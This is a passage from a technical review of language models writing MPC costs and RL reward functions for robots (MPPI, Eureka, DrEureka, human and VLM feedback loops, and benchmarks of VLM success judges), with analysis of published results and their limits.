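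Predictive sampling doesn't have this problem, since rescaling the cost doesn't change which rollout has the lowest cost. (Howell and colleagues call it "MPPI with infinite temperature", but in the formula above it corresponds to a temperature close to zero.) Scale does matter under MuJoCo MPC's optional risk setting, which puts the cost inside an exponential.

Engineers can take some of this burden off the language model. In *Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol builds costs for MPPI from a fixed list of terms, and each residual r comes with a scale s in the same units. For terms that apply throughout the motion, the cost is √(1 + (r/s)²) − 1. A residual ten times its scale adds about 9 before weighting, whereas a squared term would add 100, so one large error is less likely to outweigh the others. The controller also resets the temperature to 1 at the start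 of each stage of a task and adapts it as the rollouts come in.

*Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) adjusts the temperature according to how evenly the shares are spread. Some driving systems instead rescale the language model's cost weights to keep their average fixed. None of these methods can correct a wrong ratio between weights. If the weight on tilt is too low compared with the weight on height, the robot will lean at any temperature.

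### While the language model is writing

A language model is far too slow to run in the planning cycle. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) gives typical rates for a robot arm: the joint controller runs 1,000 times a second, MPPI plans 10 times a second, and the language model updates the cost about once a second. So during a one-second call, the arm gets a thousand motor updates and ten new plans, all based on the old cost. A model that reasons at length before it answers can take much longer.

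Continuing with the old cost while the language model writes a new one is usually sensible. A standing robot can keep standing, and the optimizer still reacts if someone bumps into it. Continuing is worse if the person typed the new instruction because the old cost was causing trouble, since a car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 20 metres during a two-second call to the model. For the same reason, a robot should be able to obey a typed "stop" without waiting for a language model.

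Checking the new cost adds to the delay. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) have GPT-4o-mini describe each proposed change in plain language, and the car's planner gets the new weights only after the passenger confirms them. This protects against misunderstandings, but the planner keeps using the old cost while the passenger reads.

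Another solution is to write all the costs before the robot moves. In the system by Lu and colleagues, the language model divides the task into stages and writes a cost for each. It also sets thresholds that define when a stage is complete, such as an object being within 10 millimetres of its target. A simple program checks the thresholds at every time step and switches to the next cost when all of them are met. The system does not need to call the language model during the motion unless the person changes the instruction.

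### Switching costs in mid-motion

Suppose the quadruped has reared up on its back legs when it receives a new cost for standing on all fours. The warm start is still a plan for staying upright, so the first random variations on that plan may all be poor ways of coming down. Language to Rewards lists no term for how hard the feet land, so the optimizer may let the robot drop.

A cost can also suit one phase of a task but not another. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested this in a simulated merge from a ramp. They asked for weights suited to a car that had already joined the lane and had a clear road ahead. When the planner used those weights from the start, the car collided with a vehicle that didn't give way. The car merged safely when the planner began with cautious weights and switched to these afterwards.

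The opposite mistake is to keep a term after it is no longer needed. In one simulated trial by Lu and colleagues, the robot had to put a blackboard eraser on a box and let go. In the last stage, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a term for holding the eraser, and the robot failed to place it. After the model was given measurements from the failed run, it removed the term and added a stage for the eraser to settle. The next attempt succeeded.

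Switching between costs too often can cause problems even if each cost works well on its own. *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (2026) derives how long a controller must stay in one mode before it may change to another. Suppose a switch can at first triple the robot's deviation from its target, and each later step shrinks the deviation by a tenth. After t steps, the deviation is at most 3 × 0.9ᵗ times its original size. That factor first falls below 1 at the eleventh step, so a controller that switches every five steps could let the deviation grow without limit. The theorem is about linear systems whose physics changes, such as a machine with several gears. A new cost changes only how the controller responds to the physics, so frequent switching probably carries a similar risk, though the exact numbers don't carry over.

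Control engineers have some experience with this from cars whose MPC weights change while driving. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024), a neural network chooses at fixed intervals from a catalogue of weight sets, each of which is safe when used all the time. This is a good precaution, but given the result about switching, it doesn't guarantee that every sequence of sets is safe. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), a network supplies the weights while the model and the constraints stay the same. Bad weights can make the car drive poorly, but they can't remove a steering limit.

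### Pushing a block with a real arm

Even a well-written cost can produce poor motion if the optimizer can't find the right plan. Two 2026 studies tested this on a real Franka arm, using hand-written costs and no language model.

Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues used the Push-T task in *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (June 2026). In this task, a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. Motion-capture cameras tracked the block. A graphics processor produced 8 to 10 plans a second, simulating 1,024 action sequences for each, while a separate program sent the arm 1,000 velocity commands a second.

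They compared four optimizers over six starting positions. Each failed in its own way, apart from the last:

- MPPI often avoided touching the block at all.
- Predictive sampling made contact readily but overshot.
- The cross-entropy method, which builds its next plan from a small group of the best samples, moved most smoothly but got stuck after its first corrections.
- Model tensor planning, which mixes small variations of the old plan with very different ones, had the lowest average error.

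A simpler simulated test suggests why. A point had to escape a U-shaped trap to reach a goal outside it, which meant first moving away from the goal. MPPI and the cross-entropy method failed in all six runs, predictive sampling escaped once, and model tensor planning escaped every time. MPPI's averaging drove the point to the middle of the trap, where the penalty for hitting the walls balanced the pull of the goal.

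In these trials, a different optimizer did better with the same cost. So if a language model writes a cost and the arm never touches the block, changing the optimizer may help, even without a stronger term for contact.

Contact also limited how far ahead the arm could plan. When the simulator advanced by more than 0.025 seconds at a time, objects sank deep into each other in a single step. The simulator then pushed them apart with large artificial forces, so friction had little effect on the predicted motion. Smaller steps avoid this but take more computing time, so the robot needs a shorter horizon to replan quickly. A short horizon makes tasks like the trap harder, because the cost has to rise before it can fall.

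The June study also tried to learn the block's properties during the task, by simulating eight versions of the physics and favouring those that best predicted the block's motion. This didn't work for mass or friction. A simulated block that is too heavy hardly moves, so its predictions can look accurate by accident, and the system came to favour heavy blocks and high friction. Varying the distance at which the simulator registers contact gave a more useful signal. On the real arm, planning across several such distances improved the final position, whether or not the system learned which ones to favour.

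### Where to spend the computing time

By October, some of the same researchers had much faster software. In *Do My Samples Help?*, Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) could simulate about 14,000 rollouts per plan in a pushing task while planning 10 times a second, not counting the overheads of a real robot. On three tasks with a real arm, they found that trying more action sequences was not the best use of this capacity.

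In the first task, the arm pushed a T-shaped block after a moving target and often hid the block from the camera. One version of the controller tried 9,600 action sequences from its single best estimate of the block's position. The other tried only 600 sequences, but tested each from 16 plausible positions. Over 20 trials per setting, the second version followed the target more closely with both predictive sampling and the cross-entropy method, so trying more sequences didn't make up for errors in the position estimate.

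The second task was to balance a ball on a rimless plate while making it follow a target that moved in a circle. At the start of each rollout, the simulated ball rolled too slowly because the simulator's contact forces hadn't yet settled. Dierking and colleagues let the simulation run for 12 steps before they started counting the cost, and the arm kept the ball on the plate and near the target for two minutes. With 5 steps or fewer, the arm reacted too late, and with 25, the simulated ball got too far ahead. Without these extra steps, the controller had time to try more actions and plan about 40 times a second instead of 20, but it couldn't track the target reliably.

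Friction mattered in the third task because the arm had to slide a puck to a target with one strike and could not correct a mistake by replanning. The wrong friction value produced large misses. Splitting the samples across ten friction values between 0.01 and 0.8 helped only slightly. Accuracy improved clearly when the system compared its predictions with the puck's path after each shot and narrowed the friction range before the next one.

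In simulated tests of the pushing task, by contrast, a moderate error in mass or friction made little difference when the controller replanned 10 times a second, because each new measurement corrected the last prediction before the error could build up. The errors grew when it replanned only two or five times a second. Frequent replanning can thus compensate for a fairly inaccurate physics model, but not for a wrong cost, since every new plan minimizes that same cost.

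## Eureka and reward code for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, there is time to test a reward in simulation before the real robot moves. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that tests hundreds of rewards this way. GPT-4 writes complete reward functions as Python code, a simulator trains a policy with each one, and GPT-4 revises the best.

### How the search works

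Eureka needs a short description of the task, part of the simulator's source code, and a fitness function. The fitness function is a separate measure of success, such as whether a cabinet drawer is open by more than 0.39 metres. A search then goes through these steps:

1. A script extracts the code that computes the robot's observations and leaves out any existing reward. From this code, GPT-4 can see which variables it may use, such as the position of each fingertip.
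2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other.
3. The simulator trains one policy with each reward function that runs without errors.
4. The fitness function scores the policies, and the system keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward and a summary of its training, and writes 16 new versions.

A search tests up to 80 rewards over five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task and used the best result, so each final reward came from up to 400 candidates. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

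Eureka has GPT-4 write 16 reward programs at a time, so the search can continue even if some of them fail to run. If half of GPT-4's programs failed, the chance of all 16 failing would be 1 in 65,536. In the experiments, the first round always produced at least one working program.

The summary in step 5 is called reward reflection. GPT-4's reward code has to return each term as well as the total, so the system can record how each term changes during training. The system then gives GPT-4 about ten values for each term and for the fitness score, with advice on reading them. If a term's value hardly changes, the policy isn't learning to improve it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it. If one term is far larger than the rest, GPT-4 should shrink it.

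A fitness score alone shows that a policy failed, but not which reward term was responsible. When Ma and colleagues removed the figures for each term and left only the fitness scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

### An edit to a reward program

In one task, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, then to another, and so on. Fitness is the number of successes in a row. GPT-4's first reward had a single term:

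reward = exp(−20 · d)

Here d is zero when the object is aligned with the target and grows as it turns away. During training, the term soon levelled off at about 0.3, while the number of successes kept rising to a maximum of 9.29. GPT-4 judged the term "mostly adequate", kept it, and subtracted a penalty p that depends on the object's angular speed ω:

reward = exp(−20 · d) − p

p = exp(−10 · (ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, and 0 otherwise

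The best score rose to 10.43.

GPT-4 described p as a penalty for large angular velocities, but once the object is turning too fast, p shrinks as the speed increases. It is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and about 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the hand loses almost no reward for turning the object much too fast.

The score may have risen because this odd penalty happened to help, or because the second training run was luckier, since each candidate gets only one run. Eureka selects rewards by their results, so it can choose one even if GPT-4's explanation of it is wrong. Anyone checking the reward should therefore read the formula as well as the explanation.

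### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 robot bodies. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym and included hovering a quadcopter and making a humanoid run. The other 20 used a pair of five-fingered hands, for example to open scissors or pour from a kettle. For comparison, they trained policies with the rewards written by the researchers who built each benchmark.

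According to the paper, Eureka's rewards outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That total of 24 out of 29 is also 83%, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins.

The average gain was 52%, based on this score:

normalized score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each word in the formula stands for the fitness reached with that reward, and "sparse" means training directly on the fitness function. A score of 1 matches the expert reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit is sensible because a few scores like the 11.98 from one of Eureka's drawer-opening rewards would have dominated the average. The lower limit helps Eureka a little because a reward that did worse than "sparse" counts as 0 instead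 of a negative number.

The comparison between Eureka's rewards and the experts' is biased in both directions. Ma and colleagues kept training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the expert rewards, which favours the experts. But Eureka chose its rewards by the same fitness function later used to score them. The experts had probably tried several versions too, though not necessarily to maximize that score.

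Some of the expert rewards were also weak. A policy trained with the expert reward for pouring from a kettle succeeded 11% of the time. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka that reward as a starting point, one round of revision raised success to 91%. GPT-4 kept the same measurements, such as the distance from the spout to the bucket, but changed their weights and how the reward depended on them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. If so, much of Eureka's advantage over experts comes from doing more tuning.

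The best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues first used a Eureka reward to train a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. This policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Policies trained only on the first stage, or on the spin from scratch, couldn't complete one cycle. So the reward needed a human-chosen curriculum, an ordering of tasks from easier to harder.

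### Free-form code and the fixed list

Ma and colleagues also built a version of Language to Rewards, in which the language model can only call reward functions from an engineer's list. Where possible, they made the list from the terms of the expert rewards, information that Eureka didn't have. This baseline did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. It did much worse on the two-handed tasks, even against Eureka's first round, when both systems had written the same number of rewards.

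The kettle task suggests why. The baseline succeeded 7% of the time. Its reward was the sum of six distances, including the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle and from each palm to the handle it should hold. One term rewarded bringing the handles of the kettle and the bucket together, which isn't necessary for pouring. The expert reward includes the distance between spout and bucket only when both hands are close to their handles, a condition that the baseline's list of terms could not express.

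Free-form code also allows rewards that rise more steeply. The drawer reward that scored 11.98 contains the term exp(20 × opening). This term is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 at the opening that counts as success, while the terms for reaching and grasping the handle are each at most 1. Once the policy starts to move the drawer, opening it further earns far more reward than anything else.

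This is fairly good evidence that dexterous tasks benefit from conditions and curves that a short list of terms doesn't offer, but weaker evidence against fixed lists in general. The baseline weighted every term equally and trained policies, whereas Language to Rewards used hand-balanced weights and MPC. A longer list with adjustable weights might have closed some of the gap.

### The fitness function

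Eureka automates reward design, but a person still has to write the fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can't determine what good performance is. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation.

The fitness function is usually easier to write than the reward function, since it only has to recognize success and doesn't have to lead a policy there. In one example from *Hyperagents* (2026), the task is to get the torso of a simulated four-legged robot as high as possible. Torso height was the right measure of success but a poor reward, because training directly on it always produced a robot that stood as tall as it could, even though jumping would have scored higher. A robot has to crouch before it jumps, which probably discouraged the first steps towards jumping.

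If the fitness function and the person's description disagree, the search follows the fitness function. The benchmark's description of one door task is muddled, and GPT-4 read that an opened door had to be closed. The fitness function counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means the door is open. The search would therefore discard a reward for closing the door, however well GPT-4 had written it.

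That helps when the description is wrong, but it also means that Eureka inherits any gap in the fitness function. For the running humanoid, fitness measures only forward speed, so the search would select a series of lunges over a steady run if the lunges were faster.

Ma and colleagues tried replacing the score with a person's comments. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward, and a person watched the trained humanoid and typed what was wrong. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. After the person commented on this, the second policy waddled like a duck with its torso very low, and the third hopped on one foot. In the fourth round, GPT-4 dropped the earlier penalty for a low torso without being asked, and the person told it to put the penalty back.

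Twenty students who hadn't worked on the project then compared videos of the final policy with videos of Eureka's best policy from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower and the fitness function would have ranked it lower. The method is slow because a person has to wait for a full training run before each comment. The comparison also covered only one task.

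### DrEureka and real robots

A fitness function that captures the task can still mislead if the robot behaves differently outside the simulator. For example, a simulated robot can often gain speed by jerking its legs in ways that would overload real motors. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) makes two additions to Eureka to deal with this, again using GPT-4.

The first was a safety instruction in the task description. For a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, it asked for steady movement, a torso height of 0.34 metres, smooth leg motion and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4's final reward multiplied five factors together:

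reward = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5g) · L · exp(−0.1c)

Here v is forward speed, h is torso height, g measures tilt, and c is how much the motor commands have changed since the last step. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

Because this reward multiplies its terms, one joint beyond its limit brings the reward for that moment to zero, however fast the robot is moving. A torso 10 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 39%. If the terms were added instead, a fast robot could offset a penalty on one term with a gain on another.

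The second addition was a way to choose how to vary the simulation. Engineers often train a policy in many slightly different simulations (domain randomization) so that it doesn't depend on one value of friction or mass. DrEureka first changes one physical property at a time and records the range over which its initial policy still works. GPT-4 reads these ranges and usually picks narrower ones for training. In one example, the policy worked with friction from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 to cover surfaces such as tiles and grass.

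GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of variations, and Ma and colleagues tested a policy for each on the real robot, with a target speed of 2 metres per second on a 5-metre track:

| Version | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and variations designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, with no safety instruction and no variations | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, average of all 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of the 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
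| DrEureka's reward, no variations | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka's reward, variations over the full tested ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka's reward, random choices within those ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4 choosing without the tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The plain Eureka policy lacked both additions, so its failure alone doesn't show which one mattered. But DrEureka's reward produced a walking robot even without variations. The safety instruction therefore seems to have enabled the robot to walk, and the variations made it faster. This conclusion is tentative because it is based on very few reward functions.

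GPT-4's general knowledge of physics wasn't enough to choose the variations. Without the tested ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously and often tripped the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues counted those trials as zero.

In a second test, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube in its palm. The best DrEureka policy turned it by 9.39 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. The average DrEureka policy turned it by 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. DrEureka cannot predict which of its policies will do best on the real robot, so the averages are a better guide to what a new user would get than the best results are.

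Ma and colleagues then trained the Go1 to walk on a yoga ball, a task for which no human design existed. In the lab, with a strap for support, it stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it kept going for more than four minutes. People still contributed a lot of the specification, including the 0.34-metre torso height for walking and a suggested weight of about 0.00001 for any torque penalty in the ball task.

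### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Many of Eureka's successors change how it searches for rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026) organizes rewards as a tree, so the search can return to an earlier branch instead of always building on the best reward from the latest round. *R^2E* (2026) criticizes Eureka for generating all its candidates in the same way and gives parallel model calls different roles. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots moving through crowds, starts from a simplified version of an existing reward.

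*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks with several steps. GPT-4o first describes the task as a graph whose nodes are stages and whose edges are the movements from one stage to the next. It then writes rewards for the stages that need learning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, analyzes videos of the trained policy and suggests changes.

The system built by Yao and colleagues averaged 74.5% success on ten simulated household tasks, compared with 42.25% for rewards taken directly from a language model without repeated revision. Success at loading a dishwasher stayed at 10% because the random placement of the furniture kept the robot from opening the door fully, which no reward could fix. When Yao and colleagues removed the graph from the system, revising the rewards brought almost no improvement. On four other simulated tasks, the system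 also beat a method that revises its rewards repeatedly. Yao and colleagues didn't compare the system with Eureka.

In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh published a broader comparison, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. They ran six published methods, including Eureka, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Most methods were allowed 40 trained policies per search. REvolve, an evolutionary method that maintains several groups of rewards at once, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The differences among the other methods were mostly too small or inconsistent to rank them.

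The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. Those four were fairly simple, such as summarizing the feedback or keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training. This is a reason to be sceptical of large gains reported for a new search method on tasks its developers chose.

In 2023, Eureka did better with two rounds of 16 rewards each than with 32 rewards written in one round. A later test re-examined this on ten robot-arm tasks with a budget of 16 rewards. On seven tasks, results were about the same whether the system wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. Revision helped on three harder tasks, which included opening a drawer and inserting a peg. Repeated rounds seem to help mainly when the first attempts fail.

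#### Doing without the fitness function

The same researchers combined a few simple choices into a new method, ERA-U, in which a vision-language model rates images of the trained policy and the search uses no benchmark score. ERA-U ranked second overall, behind a version that does use the score. The researchers had used benchmark scores on four tasks to design ERA-U, but the ranking did not change when they excluded those tasks. So for many tasks, a model can now do part of the job that Eureka left to a person.

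This works only if success is visible. When two of the researchers rated videos for task completion, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on robot-arm tasks. The correlation was only 0.36 on patient-care tasks, where a video doesn't show how hard the robot is pressing on someone's arm, and 0.26 on humanoid tasks.

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some made the humanoid flail its limbs. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, but the force measurement came from the simulator and doesn't depend on the raters' judgment. Stronger models and better searches have raised scores without ensuring that the behaviour is acceptable.

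#### Coding agents

Current coding agents can manage more of the search themselves. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a Eureka-style search in which GPT-6 Astra writes two rewards in each of two rounds, compared with Eureka's 16 in each of five. The agent compares the results and decides how to continue, whereas Eureka always kept the reward with the highest fitness score.

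Some agents also decide whether to change the reward or something else. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes Real2Worlds2Real, a system in which the agent looks at failed simulation runs and chooses between revising the reward and collecting more demonstrations. In another system, ENPIRE, coding agents inspect runs on real robots and can rewrite the policy or the training code. Before the agents begin, ENPIRE uses human feedback to set up the checks for success and safety.

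An agent can also skip reinforcement learning. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model rewrites the robot's controller after each trial, which takes much less computation than training a policy for each new reward. The paper recommends Eureka's approach where training is practical and peak performance matters most, and rewriting the controller directly where quick adaptation matters more.

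## Revising a cost after watching the robot

Few people can predict what a robot will do by reading a list of weights, but most can see when it has done the wrong thing. This makes it possible to improve a cost in rounds. The robot runs under the cost, a person or a model describes what went wrong, and the language model edits the cost for the next attempt. Under MPC, a round can take a minute or two because there is no policy to train.

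Eureka's reward reflection is a slower loop of this kind, in which training statistics describe what happened. The description can also come from a person or from a vision-language model (VLM) that is given a video. A person knows what they wanted, including things they never typed, but has to watch every attempt. A VLM can review as many attempts as the budget allows, but it may misread the images and has only the original instruction to judge them by.

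### A moonwalk in four instructions

In Language to Rewards, Yu and colleagues got a simulated quadruped to moonwalk by typing four instructions to GPT-4. The first, to stand upright on the two back feet, was also one of the test instructions, and GPT-4 set the same targets in both cases, including a height for the front paws.

The second instruction was to leave the front paws to the controller, so GPT-4 deleted their height targets. It also switched off the stepping rhythm without being asked, though this presumably made little difference because the robot was standing still.

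The third instruction was to moonwalk in this posture. GPT-4 kept the torso upright, set a backward speed of 0.2 metres per second and made the back feet step alternately. It also switched off the term that held the robot in one place, which would have opposed the walking. But it made the feet swing backwards, so the cost described ordinary backward walking.

In the fourth instruction, the person explained that the robot should move backwards while its feet swing as if it were going forwards, and asked for a speed of 0.5 metres per second. GPT-4 raised the speed and changed the swing from −0.2 to 0.2.

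So the main mistake was a minus sign, and the person could correct it by describing the motion, without reading any code. This worked because the engineers' list happened to include a term for foot swing.

In a second demonstration, a simulated arm put an apple in a drawer. The four instructions were to open the drawer, put the apple in, let go and close the drawer. These were stages of the task rather than corrections, and the person had to decide when each one was finished.

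The researchers who built the system gave both demonstrations, so they say little about how many corrections an ordinary user would need.

### Learning from past teaching sessions

A larger team at Google DeepMind measured this in 2024. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues had 35 people with no expertise in robot code teach simulated robots by typing. The 78 tasks ranged from giving a high five to plugging in a connector. The five robots were a robot dog, a mobile arm, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair without, and an arm with a three-fingered hand.

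PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, wrote the reward code, and MuJoCo MPC turned it into motion. The user watched the result and typed a correction. Each session covered one task and ended when the user marked it as a success or after seven messages without success. The median round took 56 seconds, and users spent most of their time watching the robot.

Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) PaLM 2-S on 299 successful sessions. They kept 27 of the tasks out of the training data for testing.

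"Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control" fine-tunes a language model to predict the rest of a conversation between a user and the model. It predicts what the user will probably type next, what code will follow, and so on until the user is satisfied. For each real message, the model generates eight possible continuations, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest messages, and sends only the first piece of code from it to MuJoCo MPC, which moves the robot. When the user replies, the model predicts again. Model predictive control (MPC) uses the same cycle of planning, acting and replanning, but it predicts a robot's movements instead of a person's replies.

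Liang and colleagues compared this version with three others. One was the original PaLM 2-S. Another was the original model with five relevant examples from past sessions added to its prompt. The third was a fine-tuned model that skipped the conversation and predicted only the final code. The results on the test tasks were:

| Version | Success on the first reply | Success after feedback | Total | Share of failed first replies that feedback rescued |
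|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 27% |
| Original model with past examples | 27.9% | 24.0% | 51.9% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned to predict the final code | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned to predict the conversation | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 48% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the best measure of how well each version used corrections. The model trained to predict the final code gave the best first replies, but the model trained to predict the conversation was clearly better at recovering from a bad first reply. Liang and colleagues suggest using the first model for the opening instruction and the second for everything after it.

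The average successful session also shortened from 2.4 messages to 1.9. The paper calls these messages corrections, but the count includes the opening instruction, so actual corrections fell from about 1.4 to 0.9. Users judged for themselves whether the robot had succeeded, but they didn't know which version they were using, so the comparison between versions is still fair.

Some of the improvement came from imitating the most successful users. Liang and colleagues labelled the sessions of the top 10 users and had the model treat everyone as one of them. Without this label, success on new tasks fell by 10.5 percentage points in tests on two of the robots. According to a rough classification by GPT-4, the top users were kinder than the others and used fewer exact numbers.

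Fine-tuning on the three other robots also raised success by 31.5 percentage points on the two robots without training data. But a second round of fine-tuning, on sessions with the improved models, did not raise success on the test tasks any further. Even the version that predicted conversations wrote code that ignored the user's feedback in about 11% of sessions.

PaLM 2-S is now an old model, and before fine-tuning it produced invalid code in 17% of sessions. A current model would probably start from a much higher success rate, so this kind of fine-tuning might help it less.

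Users also taught eight tasks on a real robot dog and a real arm, with four or five attempts at each. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 75% of attempts and the original in 54%. The largest drop from simulation was in knocking over a drinks can, from 100% to 20% for the fine-tuned model. The simulated can fell over at a lower arm speed than the real one, so someone teaching this task in simulation would not have seen anything to correct.

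### GPT-4o and a ball in a robot hand

Hess, Kübler and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control for Dexterous Manipulation on a Biomimetic Tendon-Driven Hand*, used GPT-4o in place of a person. Their robot hand has fingers pulled by tendons and 11 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. It had to roll a 6.5-centimetre ball in its palm, or flip the ball into the air and catch it. Engineers wrote the cost terms, which covered quantities such as the ball's position, orientation and height, and GPT-4o chose only their weights.

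In each round, the simulated hand ran with the new weights for 30 seconds, and the system recorded 10 seconds of video. GPT-4o compared the video with earlier rounds and proposed new weights. A round took about two minutes, half of which was a pause to stay within GPT-4o's per-minute data limit.

For comparison, Hess and colleagues ran what they call an exhaustive search. It tried 121 combinations of weights for ten minutes each, which took more than 20 hours per task, and scored them on measured speed or height and on how often the ball fell. The target was 1 radian per second for rolling and 15 centimetres for flipping. The simulated results were:

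| Task | Source of the weights | Motion | Drops per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | Search | About 1 radian per second | 0 |
| Rolling | GPT-4o, four rounds | About 1 radian per second | 0.6 |
| Flipping | Search | 9.6 cm high, 48 flips per minute | 1 |
| Flipping | GPT-4o, four rounds | 14.0 cm high, 91 flips per minute | 33 |

GPT-4o needed eight minutes per task instead of 20 hours, and its flips came closer to the target height. But the instruction for both tasks also required keeping the ball from falling. With GPT-4o's weights, the hand dropped the ball about once for every three successful flips, so it's hard to call the flipping task solved.

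The weights help explain the drops. For rolling, the search gave a weight of 1,000 to keeping the ball in position and 20 to turning it, while GPT-4o chose 50 and 900. Only the ratio matters under predictive sampling, the optimizer in these tests, and GPT-4o gave turning the larger weight. For flipping, the search set 500 for keeping the ball over the palm and 140 for height. GPT-4o raised both, to 800 and 1,000, with a much larger increase for height.

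On the real hand, Hess and colleagues used the weights found by search, because they caused fewer drops and repeated trials were difficult on hardware. The hand rolled the ball around only one axis, averaging 0.35 radians per second, and occasionally dropped it. When the hand flipped the ball, the ball often rose above 10 centimetres but frequently fell out of the hand. For a separate catching task, the researchers adapted the weights directly on the real hand, which held on to the ball in 24 of the 36 throws that landed in its palm.

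An earlier RL policy rolled a ball smoothly on an identical hand at 1.5 radians per second. Hess and colleagues point out that retraining that policy for a new task would take an hour, compared with eight minutes for their own method. However, the weights from those eight minutes never ran on the real hand, so this compares a policy that worked on hardware with a method tested only in simulation.

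### What a short video leaves out

GPT-4o received only a ten-second clip of each attempt, while the search measured ten minutes. With GPT-4o's final rolling weights, the ball fell 0.6 times a minute, so about nine in ten clips would contain no drop. Clips without drops give little evidence that the weight on holding the ball should be higher. Longer recordings would help, but nearly all of them would still miss a failure that happens once an hour.

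This doesn't explain the flipping result. Ten seconds with the final weights would include five or six drops, so if the earlier rounds were at all similar, GPT-4o had plenty of drops to see. Hess and colleagues report that the data limit forced them to lower the video's frame rate, which made it harder for GPT-4o to recognize what was happening. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have seen the drops but given too much priority to height. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

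Force is even harder to judge from video. If the object is rigid, a gentle grip and a crushing one can look the same, even to a person. Hess and colleagues' list of terms doesn't include contact force, so GPT-4o couldn't have penalized it directly even if the model had detected a crushing grip.

### How well models judge success

A VLM that revises a cost also has to detect when the task is done. Classifying a failure as a success ends the loop with a bad cost, while the opposite error leads to another revision, which may make a good cost worse.

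*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could tell success from failure in 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms, mostly real ones. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, and GPT-4o, the model used in the ball experiments, scored 0.69. On assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact, no model scored above 0.60, and GPT-4o scored 0.54.

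Models did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but badly when success depended on whether two things were touching. In one case, grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model was given all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. In what they describe as an informal inspection, Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it often identified an ambiguity and then concluded that the robot had succeeded. More reasoning alone is unlikely to fix this, since that model's reasoning was longer for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

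A model can also be biased toward reporting failure. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. It recognized 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. Its instructions were to report success only if the robot had fully completed the task, which may have made it stricter. These rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.78, close to the best result in FailBench.

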